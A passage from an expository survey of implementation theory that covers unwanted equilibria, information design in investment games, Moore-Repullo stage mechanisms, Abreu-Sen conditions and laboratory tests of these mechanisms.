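A target can pass every test so far and still fail to occur, because the mechanism that produces it may have other equilibria. In the example with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the lawyer recommends silence unless the other suspect has already confessed. Suppose each suspect expects his accomplice to confess whatever the lawyer says. A suspect who hears "stay silent" then knows that he is first, since otherwise his accomplice would already have confessed. He expects 0 from silence and 1 from confessing, so he confesses. A suspect who hears "confess" faces the same payoffs and also confesses. The lawyer's game therefore has another sequential equilibrium, in which both suspects confess and each gets 1 instead of 3.

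Changing the order of moves or what the suspects learn cannot remove the equilibrium in which both confess. In any extensive-form mechanism for the prisoner's dilemma, if each suspect plans to confess wherever he chooses his action, neither can influence the other's choice, and confessing is better against any fixed choice. Mutual silence is therefore never fully implementable, even though it can be sequentially implementable.

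In some games, the designer can exclude unwanted equilibria just by choosing the order of moves. In chicken, if player 2 moves first and player 1 sees his move, the only sequential equilibrium has player 2 go straight and player 1 swerve, because player 1's threat to crash is not credible. Sequential rationality ruled out some of the designer's targets earlier, but here it rules out equilibria he doesn't want.

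### Investing only if others do

Bank runs and joint investments often have several equilibria because each person wants to act only if enough others do. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2020) study two-action games in which a player gains more from the "high" action when more others take it, in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*. The players move simultaneously, and the designer controls only what they learn about an unknown state.

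In the paper's main example, two players decide whether to invest. The good and bad states are equally likely, and a player who doesn't invest gets 0.

| Payoff from investing | Bad state | Good state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1, alone | −7 | 2 |
| Player 1, if player 2 invests too | −4 | 5 |
| Player 2, alone | −8 | 1 |
| Player 2, if player 1 invests too | −5 | 4 |

The designer wants to maximize the expected number of investors. If he could also pick the equilibrium, he would tell player 1 to always invest, and player 2 to invest always in the good state and 80% of the time in the bad one. Player 2 would be just willing to obey, and the average number of investors would be 1.9. But if each player expects the other not to invest, neither invests, because investing alone would give player 1 an expected payoff of (2 − 7)/2 = −2.5 and player 2 even less.

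To guard against this, Morris and colleagues strengthen the obedience condition. Imagine that the designer approaches the players he wants to invest one at a time, in a random order that they don't observe. *Sequential obedience* requires each player to gain from investing even if he expects only the players before him in this order to invest. In symbols, for each player i who sometimes hears "invest",

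Σ ν(γ, θ) · dᵢ(γ, θ) > 0,

where the sum runs over the states θ and over the ordered lists γ that include player i. The weight ν(γ, θ) is the probability of that list and state, and dᵢ(γ, θ) is what player i gains by investing when only those before him on the list invest.

Suppose the designer wants both to invest always in the good state and half the time in the bad state. When they hear "invest", the state is good with probability 2/3. On average, player 1 then gets −1 from investing alone and 2 from investing with player 2, while player 2 gets −2 alone and 1 together. If player 1 comes first with probability p, the conditions are

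−p + 2(1 − p) > 0 and −2(1 − p) + p > 0.

The first requires p to be below 2/3 and the second above 2/3, so the plan narrowly fails. If the designer recommends investment in the bad state slightly less than half the time, p = 2/3 works. He can therefore guarantee an average of almost 1.5 investors. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the odds of coming first have to balance two players' incentives, but here the order is imaginary and no player sees another move.

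The designer can't achieve this by telling both players to invest, since both could still ignore him. Instead, he announces the bad state publicly when he doesn't want investment, and otherwise gives each player a private number. He draws a non-negative whole number m from a distribution so spread out that neighbouring numbers are almost equally likely. He then draws the players' order, and gives m + 1 to the first player and m + 2 to the second. With a small probability in the good state, he gives both players the number 1 instead.

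The spread must be wide enough that a player who gets 1 is almost certain that the state is good, so he invests whatever he expects the other to do. A player who gets 2 is either second, in which case the other has 1 and will invest, or first, in which case the other has 3. Sequential obedience makes investing worthwhile for the player with 2 even if players with 3 don't invest. The same argument then applies to players with 3, and so on through all the numbers, which leaves no other equilibrium.

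Morris and colleagues prove that sequential obedience is necessary if an outcome must occur even in the equilibrium with the least investment. It is also sufficient when combined with ordinary obedience and the correct prior over states, provided that in some state investing is best whatever the others do and everyone sometimes invests in that state. Full implementation can require more if the designer wants some players not to invest, because he must then also rule out equilibria with too much investment.

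A designer who controls the actual order of moves can do better in the example. He lets player 1 move first, without any information about the state, and lets player 2 watch. He gives player 2 an encouraging signal always in the good state and slightly less than 80% of the time in the bad one. Player 2 has no reason to infer anything about the state from player 1's move, because player 1 knew nothing about it. After seeing player 1 invest and getting the encouraging signal, player 2 strictly prefers to invest. Player 1 foresees this and expects about 5 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.4 − 7 × 0.1 = 0.2 from investing, so he invests. This is the only sequential equilibrium, and the average number of investors is almost 1.9.

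### News that arrives only if players lose confidence

*Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2023) obtains a similar result when the designer cannot change the game. A large population chooses between two actions, and the advantage of action 1 grows with the share of people taking it. Each person can switch only at random moments, and everyone sees the current shares. The designer can release public information about the state at any time.

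He stays silent as long as people switch to action 1 when they can. If too few do, he releases a signal that will very probably make people slightly more optimistic, but may make them much more pessimistic. For example, if they think the state is favourable with probability 50%, the signal might raise this to 51% with probability 20/21 and lower it to 30% with probability 1/21. He can't raise their belief for certain, because the average has to stay at 50%.

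To see why this works, suppose beliefs are close to the level at which action 1 is best whatever others do. If people began to choose action 0, the signal would probably push beliefs past that level, and later movers would choose action 1. Since people want to match later movers, choosing action 0 would be a mistake. The same argument then applies to slightly lower beliefs, because one signal would probably raise them to the beliefs just covered. Repeating the argument covers every belief at which action 1 would be worthwhile if all later movers chose it.

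When people start from such a belief, the largest path of play that any equilibrium could produce becomes the only equilibrium path. If they are too pessimistic for this, the designer must first release information that either makes them just optimistic enough or leaves them more pessimistic than before. He can then get arbitrarily close to the best result he could achieve if he chose the equilibrium himself.

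The designer is also willing to release the signal if people do deviate, up to an arbitrarily small loss, because even after bad news beliefs remain in the range where he can get everyone to choose action 1. If the bad news were conclusive, he might prefer to withhold the signal after a deviation.

The main result assumes that everyone has the same payoffs and that the designer wants as much of action 1 as possible, so it doesn't help with targets such as Aumann's lottery in chicken. It extends to games where choosing action 1 is irrevocable, as every action is in an extensive-form mechanism. Koh and colleagues also point to a 2023 paper by Sato in which the designer chooses both the order of moves and what players learn about past moves.

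### When the rules choose the outcome

The older literature on full implementation gives the designer more power, because the rules turn players' messages into an outcome, such as a sale at a certain price. This breaks the no-delegation condition, since a player's move need not determine his part of the outcome. But the designer's task is also harder, because the players know the state and he doesn't, so one mechanism must produce the right outcome in every state.

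A *choice rule* f gives the desired outcome f(θ) for each state θ. (Some authors, including Hayashi and Lombardi (2016), in *Sequential implementation without commitment*, call a choice rule "sequentially implementable" if a series of mechanisms carries it out period by period.)

Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, explain why asking the players to report the state isn't enough. Suppose the designer carries out f for the announced state if all the players agree, and otherwise imposes an outcome that everyone dislikes. Then it is an equilibrium for everyone to announce the true state, but also for everyone to announce the same false one.

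More elaborate mechanisms can remove some of these lies, but Eric Maskin showed in 1977 that a rule f is fully implementable in Nash equilibrium only if it is *monotonic*. A rule is monotonic if, whenever it chooses an outcome in one state, it also chooses that outcome in any other state where the outcome has not fallen relative to any alternative in any player's ranking. Full implementation requires this because the strategies that produce the outcome in the first state are still an equilibrium in the second, since no player has gained a reason to deviate.

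Many ordinary contracts violate monotonicity. Suppose a buyer should pay what a good is worth to him, which is 14 if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. The seller cares only about money. A sale at 10 is no less attractive to either of them when quality is high, so monotonicity would require a price of 10 in that case too.

### Announcing, challenging and choosing

Moore and Repullo get around this limit with stages and credible threats. They use *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which requires strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point where the history of play is common knowledge. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, present a version for the buyer and seller, based on an example by Hart and Moore:

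1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If he announces "high", he pays 14, gets the good, and the game ends.
2. If he announces "low", the seller can accept this or challenge it. If the seller accepts, the buyer pays 10, gets the good, and the game ends.
3. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may buy the good for 6. If he buys, the seller gets the 6 and the fine. If he refuses, the seller also pays 9 to the third party, and a fair coin decides who gets the good.

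The table gives the payoffs, with the seller valuing an unsold good at its quality.

| What happens | Buyer, high quality | Seller, high quality | Buyer, low quality | Seller, low quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer announces "high" | 0 | 14 | −4 | 14 |
| "Low", and seller accepts | 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| "Low", challenge, buyer buys | −1 | 15 | −5 | 15 |
| "Low", challenge, buyer refuses | −2 | −2 | −4 | −4 |

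We can work backwards from the last stage. When quality is high, the buyer would rather buy at 6 and end with −1 than refuse and end with −2. The seller therefore gets 15 from challenging and 10 from accepting, so he challenges. The buyer expects this, so he tells the truth and gets 0 rather than lying and getting −1.

When quality is low, the buyer would refuse the offer, since −4 is better than −5. A challenge would then leave the seller with −4 instead of 10, so he does not challenge. The buyer announces "low" and gets 0, since announcing "high" would give him −4. In both states, the buyer announces the true quality in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

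The lie can still occur in a Nash equilibrium. When quality is high, the buyer can announce "low" and plan to refuse the offer at 6, so the seller accepts the lie. But the buyer would not carry out this plan if the seller challenged him.

The offer tests the buyer's announcement because his choice depends on the true quality. After a challenge, the fine is sunk, so he compares θ − 6 from buying with θ/2 from refusing and buys if θ is above 12, which lies between the two possible values. Nobody pays the fine in equilibrium, but it has to exceed 8, or a buyer who lied about a high-quality good would lose nothing when challenged.

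Moore and Repullo show that with at least three players and a divisible private good such as money, stage mechanisms can implement any choice function under mild conditions. Two players can be enough if the mechanism can waste enough of the private good. Three stages suffice in these settings. But the general proof uses mechanisms in which players move simultaneously at each stage and choose from message sets that Moore and Repullo call "unconvincingly rich". They offer these mechanisms to show what is possible, and propose simpler ones for particular applications.

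### Which choice rules stages can implement

Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen identified a condition in 1990 that is close to an exact answer. Vartiainen (2007), in *Subgame perfect implementation*, restates the condition and gives an exact answer for three or more players.

Suppose the rule allows outcome a in state θ but not in state φ. Any mechanism that implements the rule must give someone a reason to abandon the play leading to a when the state is φ. Let D be the set of outcomes that the mechanism can produce. Abreu and Sen's *Condition α* requires a chain of outcomes in D, from d(0) = a to d(K + 1), and a chain of players, from h(0) to h(K), such that:

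- (i) d(k) Rₖ(θ) d(k + 1) for every k from 0 to K.
- (ii) d(K + 1) P_K(φ) d(K).
- (iii) d(k) ∉ Mₖ(φ, D) for every k from 0 to K.
- (iv) If every player other than h(K) ranks d(K + 1) at the top of D in state φ, then K = 0 or h(K − 1) ≠ h(K).

Here x Rₖ(θ) y means that player h(k) likes x at least as much as y in state θ, P means he strictly prefers x to y, and Mₖ(φ, D) is the set of his favourite outcomes in D in state φ.

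Under condition (i), no player in the chain wants to deviate in state θ. Under (ii), the last player's preference between the last two outcomes reverses in state φ. Under (iii), each player in the chain could hope for something better in state φ. Condition (iv) prevents the same player from making the last two moves if everyone else would be completely happy with the result.

The buyer and seller example contains such a chain, although the full theorem needs a third player. Let θ be low quality and φ high quality. The chain starts with a sale at 10, continues with a challenge that the buyer refuses, and ends with a challenge after which he buys. The seller is h(0) and the buyer is h(1). When quality is low, the seller prefers a payoff of 10 to −4 and the buyer prefers −4 to −5, so (i) holds. When quality is high, the buyer prefers −1 to −2, so (ii) holds. Each would prefer some other outcome,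 as (iii) requires. The last outcome gives the seller 15, the most he can get, but he and the buyer are different players, so (iv) holds.

If every chain has K = 0, someone's preference between a and another outcome must reverse directly. This requirement is Maskin's monotonicity. A mechanism with stages allows longer chains, in which the reversal may involve two outcomes that the rule never chooses.

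Condition α is necessary. With at least three players, it is also sufficient if the rule satisfies *no veto power*, meaning that it allows any outcome that all players but one rank at the top of D. Vartiainen replaces no veto power with two weaker requirements and proves that a rule is implementable in subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when it satisfies both.

One is *unanimity*: if every player ranks b at the top of D in state φ, then b ∈ f(φ). The other is *Condition α\**, which adds a restriction to Condition α. For each player j, it uses a set Cⱼ(a, θ) of outcomes that j can reach by deviating alone from the play that produces a in state θ. All of them must be no better for j than a in that state. Suppose that in state φ only player j ranks a below the top of D, and that the chain has K = 0. Then

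if b ∈ Mⱼ(φ, Cⱼ(a, θ)) and b ∈ Mᵢ(φ, D) for every i ≠ j, then b ∈ f(φ).

If b is the best outcome that the only possible deviator can reach, and everyone else ranks b at the top, then b will be an equilibrium outcome, so the rule has to allow it.

Vartiainen shows with a voting example why this is needed. Voters 1 and 2 always rank a and b equal first, followed by c, d and e. Voter 3 ranks the options d, e, c, a, b in state θ and c, d, e, b, a in state φ. The Borda rule, which gives an option a point for each option that a voter ranks below it, chooses a in state θ and c in state φ. In state φ, only voter 3 might want to deviate from the play that leads to a in state θ. His deviations can lead only to a or b, since he would have used any that led to c, d or e in state θ. He therefore chooses b, voters 1 and 2 do not object, and b is an equilibrium outcome in state φ. So no stage mechanism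 can implement the Borda rule, although the rule satisfies Condition α and unanimity.

If players are never indifferent between outcomes, Condition α\* adds nothing to Condition α. The rule is then implementable exactly when it satisfies Condition α and unanimity.

### Compensation and approval in the laboratory

These results assume that players reason backwards and expect others to do the same. Hal Varian's 1994 *compensation mechanism* applies the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. Before they play, each player makes a binding offer to pay the other for cooperating. If the payoffs aren't too unequal, both cooperate in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. In Andreoni and Varian's 1999 experiment, players cooperated only 50.5% of the time.

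Saijo, Masuda and Yamakawa (2017), in *Approval Mechanism to Solve Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared it with a simpler alternative. Their players get 14 each if both cooperate and 10 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, he gets 7 and the other gets 17. In the approval mechanism, each player sees what the other did and then approves or rejects it. If either rejects, each gets 10, as if both had defected.

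The approval mechanism has unwanted subgame-perfect equilibria. After both players have cooperated, each can reject because he expects the other to reject, in which case his own vote makes no difference. These equilibria disappear if players never use *weakly dominated* strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Rejecting mutual cooperation is weakly dominated because its only possible effect is to lower a player's payoff from 14 to 10. In the compensation mechanism, by contrast, subgame perfection leaves only cooperation, but eliminating weakly dominated strategies also leaves outcomes with defection.

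At Osaka University, the researchers ran three sessions of each mechanism and one session of the prisoner's dilemma alone. In each session, 20 subjects played 19 rounds and never met the same partner twice.

| | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in all rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval mechanism | 90% | 93.2% |
| Compensation mechanism | 63.3% | 75.2% |
| No mechanism | – | 7.9% |

There was no game in which both players rejected mutual cooperation. The approval mechanism's unwanted equilibria therefore did little harm, because they relied on choices that nobody had a good reason to make.

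Under the compensation mechanism, many failures came from indifference. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 3, so an offer of 3 leaves the player indifferent, and an offer of 4 makes cooperation strictly better. In 83 of 570 games, one player offered 3 and the other offered 4, and the player who would have received only 3 defected. Another difficulty arises in the unequal games studied in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2007). Offers that can support cooperation turn the second stage of these games into a coordination game, so players are again unsure what to expect from each other.

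### How far people reason backwards

Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, tested mechanisms that need many more steps of reasoning. In their game, two players each choose a or b. Each gets 100 if both choose a, 200 if both choose b, and nothing if their choices differ. The mechanism is supposed to make them choose a.

It splits the game into ten pieces, each worth a tenth of the payoffs, and adds a fine of 50. In the sequential version, the players take turns, and whoever chooses b last pays the fine. Player 2 makes the final choice, and he chooses a because b would earn him at most 20 and incur the fine of 50. Player 1 then has no reason to choose b just before that, and the same reasoning applies back to the first piece. In the simultaneous version, both players submit all ten choices at once, and whoever has the earliest b in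 his list pays the fine. A similar argument then works forwards from the first piece.

The researchers ran five sessions of each version with 16 or 18 subjects, who played three practice rounds and fourteen paid ones. The predicted outcome occurred in 15% of the paid simultaneous games and 10% of the paid sequential ones. Subjects did take the first step, since 98% of second movers avoided ending with b. But early in the sessions they typically chose a only three or four times out of ten. They chose it more often with experience, and in the last round the predicted outcome occurred in 30% of the simultaneous games and 18% of the sequential ones.

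This was a hard test because the mechanism pushed players towards the equilibrium that was worse for both. If both players always chose b, each would get at least 150 even after paying a fine, while the predicted outcome gave them 100 each. Subjects who stopped reasoning early, or who hoped that their partners would, often earned more as a result.

### Sellers who fear retaliation

Moore and Repullo's mechanism needs only three stages, but it also fails in the laboratory. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2016) found that many subjects lied even when both sides knew the value of the good. A substantial share of the lies came from subjects with pessimistic beliefs.

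Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, trace much of the problem to the fines. A buyer who has lied and faces a legitimate challenge may be angry enough to refuse the offer, even though accepting would pay him more. In the example with a high-quality good, refusing costs the buyer only 1, because he ends with −2 instead of −1, but costs the seller 17, who ends with −2 instead of 15.

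A seller who thinks the buyer will retaliate with probability q expects 15 − 17q from challenging and gets 10 from accepting the lie. He challenges only if q is below 5/17, or about 29%. If buyers know that sellers are this cautious, they gain by lying.

A larger fine doesn't necessarily help. With a fine of 20, the seller would get 26 from a successful challenge and −13 if the buyer retaliated, so he would challenge as long as the chance of retaliation was below 41%. But Fehr and colleagues find that large fines provoke people to retaliate. They can account for this behaviour by adding a taste for reciprocity to the players' preferences, and use this to design another mechanism that achieves high rates of truth-telling and efficiency.

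### A little doubt about quality

Even if players reason perfectly, Moore and Repullo's mechanism depends on their being certain of the state. In the 2012 paper, Aghion and colleagues give the buyer and seller private signals of quality that are almost always right. For example, high and low quality might be equally likely, with the seller's signal wrong about 1% of the time and the buyer's about 0.01% of the time.

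If the buyer always reported his signal honestly, a seller with a high signal who heard "low" would conclude that the buyer's signal was low. Because the buyer's signal is more accurate than his own, the seller would put the probability of low quality at about 99.5% and would not challenge. A buyer with a high signal could then also announce "low" and get a good worth about 14 for 10, so honesty is not an equilibrium. Aghion and colleagues show that even with randomization, no sequence of equilibria approaches honest play as the errors shrink.

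A small doubt can also make the buyer's empty threat credible. Suppose instead that both signals are equally accurate, but when they disagree, the low one is almost certainly right. In one sequential equilibrium, the buyer always announces "low" and the seller never challenges. If the seller challenged by mistake, the buyer would conclude that the seller had seen a low signal and that quality was low. He would then refuse the offer, preferring −4 to −5, so the seller is right not to challenge.

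Sequential equilibrium allows this belief because sellers with low signals may be much more likely to challenge by mistake. The designer used this freedom over beliefs to make punishments credible in chicken, but here it supports an equilibrium he was trying to exclude.

Other mechanisms have the same problem. The designer needed stages to implement non-monotonic rules, and Aghion and colleagues prove that whenever a finite extensive-form mechanism implements such a rule in subgame-perfect equilibrium, arbitrarily small doubts about the state can create a sequential equilibrium with a wrong outcome.

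One response is to consider only certain kinds of doubt. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, argues that players typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does. This assumption excludes the example with equally accurate signals, but not the one in which honesty fails, because there the buyer does know more about what the good is worth to him. So a designer who accepts the assumption still can't rely on the simple mechanism with its fine of 9.

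Another response is to assume less about how players reason. According to Koh and colleagues, Chen, Holden, Kunimoto, Sun and Wilkening (2023) replace backward induction with *initial rationalizability*. Players then start with common knowledge that everyone is rational, but may believe anything after a surprise. A mechanism that works under this assumption works even if the seller doubts that a buyer who has just lied will respond sensibly to a challenge.

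Aghion and colleagues also suggest changing who owns the assets. A seller who owns an asset that he can use elsewhere has an outside option. If only one side knows the good's value, this option can lead to more efficient trade and investment than a contract or mechanism without one.
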